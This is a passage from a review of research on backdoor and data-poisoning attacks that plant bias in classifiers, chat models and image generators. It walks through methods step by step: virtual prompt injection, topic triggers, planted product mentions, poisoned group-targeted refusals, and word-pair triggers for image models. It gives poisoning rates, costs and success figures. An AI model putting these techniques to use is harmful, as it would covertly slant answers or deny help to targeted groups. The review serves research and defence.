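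The highest PBias figures come from AgNews, which is the least convincing example of unfairness. Xue and colleagues identified news about Asia with a long list of keywords, including the names of countries, politicians and landmarks. These keywords make the group easy for a network to recognise, which may partly explain the high figures. Misclassifying an article about Japan as "sports" is also a different kind of harm from failing to flag abuse of Jewish people.

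For comparison, Xue and colleagues ran the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which has no trigger, on Jigsaw, again at a poisoning rate of 15%. CBias was 75.8 points, and overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 71.2%. They report this drop as 16.3 points, but their table implies 18.1. A drop that large would mean that roughly a quarter of the test comments concerned the target group, assuming the attack did not affect accuracy on the other comments.

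The comparison may overstate how well the older attack works. Elsewhere in the paper, Xue and colleagues report that its success rate is only about 26% when half the data is poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with a 75.8-point gap when 15% is poisoned.

### How far the results depend on the poisoner's resources

Xue and colleagues describe a poisoner who does not know the developer's architecture, but they obtained BadFair's main result, a PBias of 45.5, by optimising the trigger on one RoBERTa model and attacking another. PBias was 35.2 when they optimised the trigger on XLNet instead, and 37.8 when they used DeBERTa, a related language model. These two figures are better estimates of what the described attacker could do, and both are well above the 25.6 of the hand-made trigger.

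The form of the trigger made at least as much difference. PBias was 21.0 with a single token (a word or piece of a word), 45.5 with three and 52.3 with five. A longer trigger gives the optimisation more tokens to adjust, though readers can presumably notice it more easily. Xue and colleagues also tried using a sentence structure as the trigger, which would look more natural than inserted words. The optimisation does not work on sentence structures, and PBias was only 20.8.

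The effect of the poisoning rate was less regular. PBias was 22.6 at a rate of 1%, 49.4 at 5%, 45.5 at 15% and 59.8 at 30%. The dip at 15% is probably chance, and differences of a few points mean little because the tables don't report the spread between runs. The success rates show a clearer pattern. At 1% (about 1,800 of Jigsaw's 180,487 training comments), the attack succeeded on 82.2% of the target group, but also on 42.3% of everyone else. At 30%, it succeeded on 13.5% of everyone else.

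An attacker needs far less data to plant a backdoor than to confine it to one group. The main experiment used about 27,000 poisoned comments, which is a lot for an attacker who is assumed to control only a small part of the dataset.

### The same attack on images

TrojFair came out ten months before BadFair, from an overlapping team, and has the same design. In the main experiments, the trigger was a small patch in one corner of the picture. Zheng and colleagues tested it on three datasets:

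- FairFace contains 108,501 photographs of faces, which the model sorted into five age bands. The target group was women and the target class was "0–9 years".
- Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 clinical photographs of skin conditions. The target group was patients with dark skin and the target class was "malignant".
- ISIC contains 33,126 images of skin conditions. The target group was patients under 20 and the target class was squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

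They attacked both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on each. The first figure in each pair is again for a model trained without poison.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Gap on clean inputs | Success, target group (%) | Success, others (%) | PBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | ResNet-18 | 71.7 / 71.6 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 97.1 | 22.1 | 49.6 |
| FairFace | ViT | 72.6 / 71.5 | 1.06 / 1.28 | 97.6 | 13.5 | 59.2 |
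| Fitzpatrick17k | ResNet-18 | 80.4 / 79.9 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 93.6 | 12.4 | 57.6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | ViT | 78.3 / 78.1 | 4.75 / 6.74 | 92.5 | 14.2 | 54.2 |
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 86.8 / 86.4 | 13.13 / 13.73 | 88.9 | 4.3 | 65.7 |
| ISIC | ViT | 87.3 / 87.0 | 12.92 / 12.54 | 88.8 | 3.6 | 65.7 |

PBias figures from different datasets are not directly comparable, because the accuracy gap between groups cannot exceed the accuracy for the better-treated group. A model that gets only 72% of clean faces right can hardly have a PBias above 72, so 59.2 on FairFace is closer to the maximum than 65.7 on ISIC.

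On ISIC, the poisoned models were not really fair on clean inputs, although Zheng and colleagues describe them that way. Even without poisoning, accuracy for patients under 20 differed from accuracy for older patients by 13 points, and the attack left that gap about the same. TrojFair therefore preserves whatever fairness or unfairness the model would have had anyway. An auditor of the ISIC models would have found the age gap and could easily have assumed it was the only problem.

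The attack weakened less here than it did with text when the poisoner didn't know the developer's architecture. Zheng and colleagues optimised a trigger on ResNet-18 and used it to poison three other image classifiers, which gave a PBias between 44.0 and 45.1, compared with 49.6 when the architecture was known. Spreading the trigger faintly over the whole picture instead of using a patch raised PBias to 69.1, almost as high as the model's clean accuracy. Raising the poisoning rate had a similar effect to the one in BadFair. The attack succeeded on 87.6% of the women and 40.9% of the men at a rate of 1%, and on 97.2% of the women and 20.8% of the men at 30%.

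Someone who writes an abusive comment can add the trigger themselves, and benefits if the filter lets the comment through. In the medical scenario, a patient has no reason to add a patch that produces a false cancer diagnosis, so someone else would have to tamper with the images or the equipment. Zheng and colleagues suggest the motive could be profit or a wish to cause chaos, but they tested only how the model responds to the trigger.

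Luo and Shu have since tried both attacks on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes pictures and text. They poisoned 10% of the data, with equal numbers of men and women. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, the target group was women and the target class was melanoma. After the TrojFair attack, the model answered correctly for 10.1% of triggered images of women and 74.4% of triggered images of men, a PBias of 64.3. BadFair produced a PBias of 55.7. On chest X-rays, with men as the target group and an enlarged heart as the target class, PBias was 34.1 for TrojFair and 32.1 for BadFair. The model was much less accurate on the X-rays overall, which left less room for a gap.

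This evidence is useful because it comes from a separate team, which used the older attacks as baselines for its own attack and had no reason to overstate how well they worked. The conditions were easier, though, because the attacker in this study controls the training and hands over a finished model. On clean skin images, CBias was 9.3 points for TrojFair and 8.3 for BadFair, higher than in any of the original TrojFair and BadFair results except those on ISIC. Luo and Shu report no results for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of this bias the attacks caused. Most of the gap on triggered skin images disappeared when Luo and Shu trained the models further on other data.

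### Natural phrases and features as triggers

BadFair's triggers are unrelated to the group they harm. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) instead made the trigger refer to the group. They inserted a short sentence praising a male actor into film reviews and relabelled those reviews as negative. They wanted the model to treat praise of strong male actors as a sign of a negative review. As with a topic trigger, ordinary users might set off the backdoor themselves.

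The experiments covered seven kinds of model and two datasets, IMDb, which has 50,000 reviews, and SST, which has shorter, single-sentence reviews. When the trigger sentence was added to positive reviews, BERT labelled all of them negative with as little as 1% of the training data poisoned. RoBERTa did the same from 3% on IMDb and 1% on SST. An LSTM, an older kind of network, also mislabelled all of the positive reviews on IMDb, but it mislabelled none on SST even with 15% of the training data poisoned. On reviews without the trigger, the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell by no more than 2.3 points.

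Yavuz and Gursoy tested whether the models had learned more than a fixed phrase by replacing the adjective in the sentence with one that had not appeared in the poisoned examples. The results were erratic. On IMDb, BERT's success rate was 24% with 1% of the data poisoned and 100% from 3% upwards. On SST, RoBERTa's was 100% at the lowest poisoning rate, then 0%, 3%, 70% and 100% as the rate rose. When they had another model paraphrase the triggered reviews, success rates with BERT and RoBERTa ranged from 0% to 42%, so ordinary reviewers who praised an actor in their own words would often not set off the backdoor.

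All these percentages probably come from a very small sample. Nearly all the success rates for the original and altered sentences are multiples of 1/33, and those for paraphrases are multiples of 1/165, which suggests that Yavuz and Gursoy used 33 reviews with five paraphrases of each. A perfect score on 33 reviews could still occur if the true rate were about 91%.

Yavuz and Gursoy conclude that the models acquired a gender bias, but they do not report what happens when the same sentence praises a woman. As in the experiments that relabelled only the target group, every example with the trigger had the same label, so a rule such as "a short sentence praising an actor means negative" fits the data as well as a rule specific to men. The success with new adjectives could also come from a model that ignores the adjective and responds to the rest of the sentence. For some triggers, BERT's rate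 stayed at 100% however far the new adjective was from the original in meaning. To make the backdoor specific to men, a poisoner would probably need correctly labelled reviews that contain the same sentence about a woman, which anti-poisoning would supply.

A natural trigger can still harm one group more than another, even if the backdoor works equally well on everyone, because the trigger may be more common in that group. *FIDA* (2026) presents an attack on facial-recognition models whose triggers are features such as glasses, lip colour, eyebrows and facial hair. Someone with the chosen feature may set off the backdoor by accident, and if that feature is facial hair, nearly all of those people will be men. *FIDA* compares the attack's success across demographic groups but does not measure how often people would set it off by accident.

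## Triggers that slant what a language model says about a topic

Open questions put to a language model, unlike classification tasks, have no single right answer. Asked to assess a politician's health plan, a model can emphasize the cost or the number of people covered, so an answer that is fluent, relevant and factually correct can still favor one side. A user whose question sets off a topic trigger has no reason to suspect that the model treats other subjects more fairly.

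*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that leading models already vary their emphasis, tone and caveats when they answer matching questions about left-wing and right-wing subjects, and that users often find this hard to notice in a single response. The paper defines bias as inconsistency, so someone who says they hate cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. An auditor therefore has to compare answers to matched questions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test for planted preferences between rival companies, checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a favourable sentence about one company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

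*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an early attack of this kind, in which a summarising model was trained to put a positive "spin" on any article that contained a chosen name. During training, a second model scored the sentiment of the summaries. The loss rewarded accurate summaries throughout, and positive ones when the name was present. The share of summaries that the second model classed as positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the name appeared, and was 40.3% when it did not. Word overlap with human-written summaries, a standard measure of quality, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The attack needed this elaborate procedure because a poisoner had no ready supply of slanted summaries to train on, but language models can now write them on request.

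### Virtual prompt injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used such a model to write the poison, in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They wanted the poisoned model to behave as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's question, but only on a chosen topic:

- M(x) = the response to x ⊕ p, if x belongs to X_t
- M(x) = the response to x, otherwise

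Here x is the user's question, X_t the set of all questions on the topic, p the hidden instruction and ⊕ the joining of two pieces of text. The instruction is "virtual" because it never appears in what the model reads, either in training or in use. The attack has four steps:

1. The poisoner collects varied questions on the topic. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write them.
2. Another model, the teacher, answers each question with the hidden instruction attached. In these experiments, the instruction asked it to make the sentiment towards the topic subtly more negative, or more positive, where appropriate.
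3. The poisoner removes the instruction and pairs each original question with its slanted answer.
4. The pairs go into a dataset that a developer uses for fine-tuning.

The developer's model trains on ordinary questions about one topic, paired with slanted answers. Only the topic of these questions accounts for the slant, and the dataset's answers on other topics are normal, so the model learns to slant its answers on that topic alone.

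Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of the examples (1%), asked the model 200 new questions about each topic, and had ChatGPT classify the sentiment of the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with the intended sentiment. In the columns marked "told openly", the model received the instruction together with the question.

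| Topic and intended slant | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told openly | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 83.5 |

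The poisoned model was more slanted than a clean one that received the instruction openly. Alpaca is not very good at following such instructions, but it can imitate examples from a teacher that is. The same questions with ordinary answers left the negative shares at 0.5%, 4.0% and 8.5%, so extra questions about the topic do not explain the effect. The choice of questions does matter. AutoPoison, an attack that applies the hidden instruction to randomly chosen questions, produced negative shares of 10.5%, 34.5% and 22.0%.

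Abortion was the hardest topic to slant negatively, possibly because the poisoned text about it was often not negative. The teacher model gave negative answers about abortion only 34% of the time when told to (last column of the table), and the poisoned model closely matched the teacher on every topic. This explanation is simpler than the one Yan and colleagues suggest, which is that Alpaca had already been trained on so much text about abortion, whereas OpenAI was a newer subject.

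With only 26 poisoned examples (0.05% of the data), 26% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 the share was 40%. Using more than 520 made no further difference. The share of negative answers has a ceiling because some questions, such as whose vice president Biden was, leave no room for a slant. Yan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

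The slant was almost entirely limited to the chosen topic. On general questions, GPT-4 rated the poisoned models' answers between 5.0 and 5.2 out of 10, against 5.1 for clean Alpaca. On the chosen topics, the negative slant lowered the rating from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. A strong model used as a judge could therefore detect a problem if someone asked about the right topic. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and found the bias hard to identify without outside references, but they did not test this on ordinary readers.

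### A larger comparison, with the model's builder as poisoner

A company or government that builds a model may itself want to slant it. It can then poison as much of the data as it likes and change the training freely. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of poisoner in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, with more than 1,000 evaluations. They mainly used Llama-2-7B-chat, took their topics and test questions from Yan and colleagues, and poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data.

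Das and colleagues compared five methods. Two of them, CBA and EmbedX, use token triggers. CBA needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, and EmbedX adjusts the model's internal representation of the trigger words. The other three methods use the topic as the trigger. Virtual prompt injection uses GPT-4 as the teacher. The method labelled SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers that Llama wrote. DPO uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the slanted one to its own original answer. They also ran each method with "concatenation", in which the slanted answer follows a normal one in the same training example.

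GPT-5-nano scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and Das and colleagues divided the score by 10. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 on all three topics. Below, the columns for individual poisoning rates show averages over the topics, without concatenation.

| Method | Trigger | Negative, 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% | Negative, all rates | Negative, all rates, with concatenation | Positive, all rates |
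|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Tokens | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| EmbedX | Tokens | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Virtual prompt injection produced the strongest negative slant on average and did not reduce the model's general ability. The model scored 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, both before and after poisoning. DPO without concatenation lowered the score to 0.41.

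In the tests by Das and colleagues, CBA became more effective as the poisoning rate rose, but virtual prompt injection was as strong at 5% as at 100%. The second result fits the plateau that Yan and colleagues had found at 1%, although Das and colleagues write that effectiveness generally rose with the poisoning rate, in contrast to earlier reports of a plateau. Concatenation raised the average score for virtual prompt injection from 0.37 to 0.48, an effect that Das and colleagues describe as negligible. Most of that rise came from abortion, where the average score went from 0.23 to 0.49.

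Das and colleagues conclude more broadly that topic triggers generally work better than token triggers for negative slant. This conclusion depends heavily on virtual prompt injection, since SFT did no better than the two token methods. They think virtual prompt injection did best because GPT-4 wrote its training text, while the other methods relied on the weaker Llama. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. When all the data was poisoned, SFT reached 0.42 using Llama's text, slightly above virtual prompt injection without concatenation. Llama's answers were evidently negative enough to teach a strong slant, but they had almost no effect when half the data was clean. The methods also differed in their training settings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of text quality from the effects of the other differences between them.

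It is also unclear whether the bias was still conditional at 100%. A model trained only on slanted answers about one topic has no examples of normal answers about others, so it could become more negative about everything. Yan and colleagues checked for this with questions on contrasting topics. Das and colleagues measured negativity on the poisoned topic and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that would not reveal a change of tone.

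### Why positive slant barely registered

No method made the model much more positive. The best score for any combination of topic, method and poisoning rate was 0.10, only 0.03 below the baseline, and DPO usually made the answers slightly more negative. Das and colleagues attribute this to the model already being positive about all three topics, which left little room for improvement. They add that this particularly affects DPO, because the preferred and rejected answers are then much alike.

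Their other reason is that positive text was harder for this model to learn. To test this, they measured how likely the unpoisoned model was to produce the slanted answers in the training data:

- Perplexity = exp(average loss per token), which is higher for text that the model finds more surprising
- Margin = log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, y⁻ is the negative answer, and y⁺ is the positive one. A margin above zero means the model is more likely to give the negative answer than the positive one.

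| Topic | Perplexity, positive answers | Perplexity, negative answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

The two explanations are somewhat at odds, because a model whose own answers are mostly positive should assign high probability to positive text. Perhaps the positive training answers were unusually gushing, and the model assigned them low probability more because of their style than their opinion.

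The scoring may matter more than either reason. The judge rated answers for negativity, and a neutral answer and a supportive one could both score close to zero, so the scale could barely register a shift from one to the other. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly, and found that poisoning raised their share on abortion from 35.5% to 73.0%. They used a different base model, but their result shows that poisoning can produce a positive slant where the model does not already have one. The small changes in the 2026 scores are therefore weak evidence that models are safe from a poisoner who wants to promote a product or a politician.

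All the scores come from one automatic judge, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared them with human ratings. The base model dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. Das and colleagues expect the mechanism to be the same in other models, but the only other model they tested was a larger Llama 2. They also tried two backdoor-removal methods on the poisoned models, with mixed success.

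### What makes a planted preference easy to learn

Sentiment is hard to score, so in *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) planted mentions of a particular year, animal, place or person, which are easier to count. They trained 12 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters to include the mention when carrying out a certain writing task, usually composing a poem from a title, so the task itself was the trigger. They added only 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. Planting a mention resembles product placement more than a slanted opinion, but it let them vary one feature of the poison at a time.

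Across all 12 models and 16 versions of the poison, an average of 38.8% of the poems contained the planted content. With the most effective version for each model, the rate was above 70% for 11 models. On unrelated tasks, the average was 0.47%, although two models exceeded 1%. The next table gives average success rates for the features that made the most difference.

| Feature | Easier to learn | Harder to learn |
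|---|---|---|
| Mentions of one fixed word per poisoned example | Five: 57.7% | One: 26.0% |
| Kind of content, if any member of a category counts | Years: 77.9% | Personal names: 12.7% |
| Length of the output | 100 words: 33.7% | 1,000 words: 11.4% |
| Task | Poem from a title: 39% | Story from a list of facts: 12% |
| Weights that training changes | A small added set: 43.1% | All of them: 4.7% |
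| Text that counts towards the training loss | The answer only: 38.6% | Question and answer: 17.7% |

Repeating the content within an example helps because each mention is another opportunity for training to link it with the task. With only 10 examples, repetition roughly doubled the success rate.

The models learned compact, regular categories more easily than open-ended ones. The poisoned examples for years contained only seven different years from a fixed list of 56, but the models used 39 on average, so they had learned the category. With personal names, they mostly repeated the two or three most familiar ones from the poisoned examples. A poisoner who wanted to promote one person would do much better to use only that person's name, since poisoning with a single name succeeded 50.4% of the time with five mentions per example.

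The effect was weaker in long outputs and in tasks whose input left the model less freedom. The story task, for example, supplied about 56 words of facts, compared with a title of about three words in the poem task. When Sun and colleagues put the planted content in the first fifth of the poisoned answers, the success rate on 1,000-word outputs rose from 13.2% to 45.6% for a planted year and from 15.4% to 55.6% for a planted place.

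The largest contrast in the table is between training methods. The better result came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in those weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so part of the gap may reflect larger training steps. Full fine-tuning does not protect against poisoning in general, since Yan and colleagues used it on Alpaca and needed only a few dozen examples.

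Sun and colleagues found almost no relationship between model size and success across 864 configurations. The correlation was 0.05 after they controlled for the other features, which is indistinguishable from zero. Common words were somewhat easier to plant than rare ones, but this finding is based on only four words. It also contrasts with Yan and colleagues' suggestion that less familiar subjects are easier to slant. Both could be right, because making a model use a familiar word differs from overturning its opinion of a familiar subject.

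*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attack's success on a particular model can be hard to predict. The researchers poisoned 3% of a preference dataset, which contains pairs of answers with the better one marked, so that 21 models would mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration after a token trigger. In Llama-2-7B, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 95.9 percentage points for Trump and 94.9 for Starbucks, but by only 4.3 for Tesla. The average increase over the four subjects was 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14B and 0.7 for Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and an auditor who tested for only one planted name could easily misjudge a model's vulnerability to others.

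### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusals are easy to teach through poisoning partly because they are short, nearly always worded the same way, and placed at the very start of the answer. Chat models can also already refuse, because developers train them to turn down dangerous requests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) redirects this behavior with an attack called Subversive Alignment Injection. The poisoned model refuses harmless requests about a chosen topic or group but answers the same requests about others.

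The poisoned data pairs harmless questions about the target group with polite refusals. It also repeats those questions about a different group and gives helpful answers. Like the correctly labelled examples in BadFair, these helpful answers teach the model that the reason for refusing is the group and not the question. Al Mamun and colleagues assume that the poisoner trains a LoRA add-on with this data and publishes it for others to download.

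The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. When 12% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, four models refused between 87.8% and 90.5% of questions about the targets on average, and only about 2% of questions on other subjects. With 2% poisoned, Llama-2-7B still refused 68% and Llama-3.1-8B about 72%. A narrower target took less poisoned data, and with only 0.2% poisoned, the same two models refused 73% and 76% of questions about the Democratic Party's health policy. To block a whole group, the poisoner has to cover many kinds of question, because the model still answers questions that are unlike any of the poisoned examples.

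Al Mamun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why refusal is easy to plant. They measure the cost of a new behaviour by how far the model's probabilities have to move from their original values, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

- Minimum cost of refusing with probability α = D(α ‖ p_R)
- Minimum cost of giving new content with probability α = D(α ‖ p_S) + Δ
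- D(α ‖ p) = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Here p_R is the original probability of a refusal, and p_S is the original probability of the new content. Δ is zero or more and represents the change required in how the model words its answers. In an invented example, the poisoner wants a 90% success rate, and the model originally refuses 1% of the time and gives the desired content 0.01% of the time. The total change required is about 3.8 for refusal and at least 8.0 for the new content.

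The argument holds when refusal was initially at least as likely as the new content. Al Mamun and colleagues wrongly state that a positive Δ would also be enough on its own. If the model already leans towards the desired content, p_S is high, and the resulting reduction can exceed Δ. A mild slant may therefore be easier to plant than a refusal, while an extreme or unfamiliar opinion would be harder. In their experiment, refusals required smaller changes to the weights than new answers to the same 100 questions, but the researchers had deliberately chosen answers that the model was unlikely to give.

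One measure of the harm in use is the demographic parity difference, which is the difference between groups in the share of favourable outcomes. Researchers built a version of ChatDoctor, a medical advice system, on a model with 1% of its earlier training data poisoned. It refused 23 of 100 medical questions from patients described as South Asian and almost none of the same questions from patients of other ethnicities, a difference of 23 points. Across nine other kinds of chat application, including education, careers and business, the difference reached 38 points at the same poisoning rate. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the medical result is about 8 points either way, which is too small to explain the disparity.

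In another experiment, a model summarised applicants' CVs and then used the summaries to judge whether the applicants suited the job. The poison taught it not to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. All the Stanford CVs fitted the job description, but at 1% poisoning the system rejected 27% of them. It rejected 2% of the same CVs when they named another university. Al Mamun and colleagues report a disparity of about 27 points, although the two rates differ by 25. The rejected applicants would learn only that they had not got the job, whereas a patient who gets a refusal at least knows that the system did not help, though they may put it down to excessive caution.

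## Triggers that change who and what an image generator depicts

A text-to-image model first uses a text encoder to convert a written prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A second network, the diffusion model, then starts from random noise and uses those numbers as a guide to remove a little of the noise at each step until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The prompt "a doctor reading a book" does not mention the doctor's sex, skin colour, age or clothes, but the picture has to show them, so the model fills them in from associations it learned in training.

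Those associations can be lopsided without any poisoning. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) used several generators to make pictures from gender-neutral prompts, then captioned the pictures with another program. The captions for Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, contained "man" 1,326 times and "woman" 940 times. For Kandinsky, the counts were 2,033 and 536. The captioning program may itself be biased towards "man", but that would not explain why the two generators differ so much. A poisoner can also exploit the details a prompt leaves unspecified to plant a feature of their own.

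### Two ordinary words as the trigger

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted features that become much more common when two everyday words occur in the same prompt. Their attack has five steps:

1. The poisoner picks a noun and a verb or adjective, such as "doctor" and "reading", and a feature to plant, such as dark skin.
2. A language model writes varied prompts that contain both words and the feature, and a commercial image generator draws them. The researchers used GPT-4 and Midjourney.
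3. The poisoner deletes the feature from the captions. A picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading now has a caption that mentions only a doctor reading.
4. The poisoner discards pairs whose caption and picture match poorly according to CLIP, a model that scores the similarity of text and images.
5. The poisoner adds clean pairs whose captions contain only one of the two words, and fine-tunes the target model on the mixture. The main experiments used 400 poisoned pairs and 400 clean pairs for each word.

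The clean pairs serve the same purpose as the correctly labelled examples in BadFair. When Naseh and colleagues added more clean pairs, the planted feature appeared less often in response to a single trigger word.

Generating the pictures makes up for a shortage of existing ones. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, has 791 captions with both "doctor" and "reading", but only 20 of the matching pictures show a dark-skinned doctor. It has no pictures of Einstein writing in a top hat, another of the planted features.

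Naseh and colleagues estimate that the poisoned pairs cost $12 to $18. Producing 400 usable pairs takes about 500 image requests at two to three cents each, or $10 to $15, and the prompts cost another $2.80. The estimate excludes fine-tuning and the clean pairs, some of which a poisoner could take from existing collections. The conference version, *Backdooring Bias (B²) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), gives $10 to $15, which matches the earlier estimate for the images alone.

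### How often the planted feature appeared

Naseh and colleagues measured success as the share of images in which LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, detected the planted feature. They checked LLaVA against human judges on 500 images, and the two agreed on 97.6% of images for skin colour and 90.4% for the top hat.

The researchers wrote 300 varied test prompts for each trigger pair and generated 20 pictures from each prompt, or 6,000 per pair. The table gives the percentage of pictures with the planted feature. The first number in each pair of figures is for the unpoisoned model, and the one-word column averages the results for each trigger word used alone.

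| Trigger words | Planted feature | Stable Diffusion version | Both words | One word | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | XL | 12.0 / 64.6 | 4.4 / 9.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | XL | 43.9 / 68.8 | 27.6 / 36.2 | 12.2 / 14.1 |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | XL | 8.6 / 68.5 | 15.3 / 48.8 | 6.4 / 7.0 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 2.0 | 13.5 / 50.2 | 19.9 / 21.7 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
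| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 2.0 | 18.2 / 80.8 | 13.2 / 32.6 | 7.3 / 7.7 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 2.0 | 6.9 / 47.4 | 6.6 / 9.9 | 3.5 / 4.5 |

The paper's abstract describes a 4- to 8-fold rise. That holds for five of the six cases if the yellow wall's 3.7 is rounded up, but old age became only 1.6 times as common. The multiple depends heavily on how common the feature was to begin with, because a feature that already appears in 44% of pictures cannot become four times as common. A poisoner who reinforced an existing stereotype would therefore get a smaller multiple, however harmful the pictures were. The planted women professors and dark-skinned doctors went against the models' existing tendencies, and a user might think the developer was trying to make the pictures more varied.

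Sometimes one of the two trigger words was enough to produce most of the effect. "Professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7% to 59.7%, close to the 68.5% for the full trigger, so an auditor who tested that word would have found the change. The bald president was better hidden, because "president" alone raised the share of images showing him only from 8.5% to 18.6%, and "writing" alone from 0.3% to 1.0%.

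On prompts with neither trigger word, the planted feature became at most 1.9 points more common, and CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the prompt stayed within 0.1 of the unpoisoned model's score of about 22. The CLIP scores were equally stable on prompts with both trigger words.

In these experiments, a third of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Naseh and colleagues also mixed the doctor and Einstein pairs into datasets of up to 200,000 examples, and the 400 poisoned pairs made up 0.2% of the largest. The planted features still appeared clearly more often than in images from an unpoisoned model.

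### Look-alike characters in the text encoder

An earlier attack leaves the diffusion model alone and alters only the text encoder. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, used triggers such as a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to a Latin one on the screen but has a different code in the computer. They started with two copies of the encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, kept one fixed (E) and trained the other (Ẽ) to minimise this loss:

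L = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) + β × average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

Here d measures the distance between two encoded prompts. The first term keeps the altered encoder close to the original on ordinary prompts w. The second pulls the encoding of prompts v with the trigger character t towards that of a different prompt y, which the poisoner chooses. The weight β balances the two terms. If y is a fixed sentence, the trigger replaces the whole picture. To change only one attribute, the poisoner sets y to the user's own prompt with a word for that attribute in it, and the diffusion model draws what the altered prompt describes.

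A single backdoor took less than two minutes to plant. Struppek and colleagues put as many as 32 in one encoder with only a slight loss of accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. They mainly use example pictures to show changes to a person's appearance, so they give no success rate for these changes comparable to the percentages above. The attack sometimes failed on celebrities, whose looks are hard to override. It requires the victim to download the altered encoder, whereas the word-pair attack can work through contributed data.

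A benign user could set off the word-pair backdoor by accident, but would rarely type a look-alike character from another alphabet. Someone else would normally have to insert it, for example through a tool that rewrites prompts or a prompt copied from a website. A simple filter for foreign characters could catch it, though Struppek and colleagues note that this would not work for emojis or acronyms. The method also works with ordinary words as triggers. In one demonstration, they attached extra attributes to the word "male", which any user might type.

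Users may rarely include both trigger words by accident. Naseh and colleagues searched two large collections of real prompts, one of which covers 14 million generated images, and found so few with both words that they had GPT-4 write all the test prompts containing the pair. A poisoner who wanted to reach many people would need a more common pair, which an auditor would also be more likely to try.

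The trigger condition can lie outside the prompt. In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) insert a small module after the text encoder that slants pictures across many different prompts without relying on a fixed visual feature such as skin colour. They point out that a company offering image generation online could switch the module on for selected internet addresses and give everyone else normal results.

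### Why one picture is not enough

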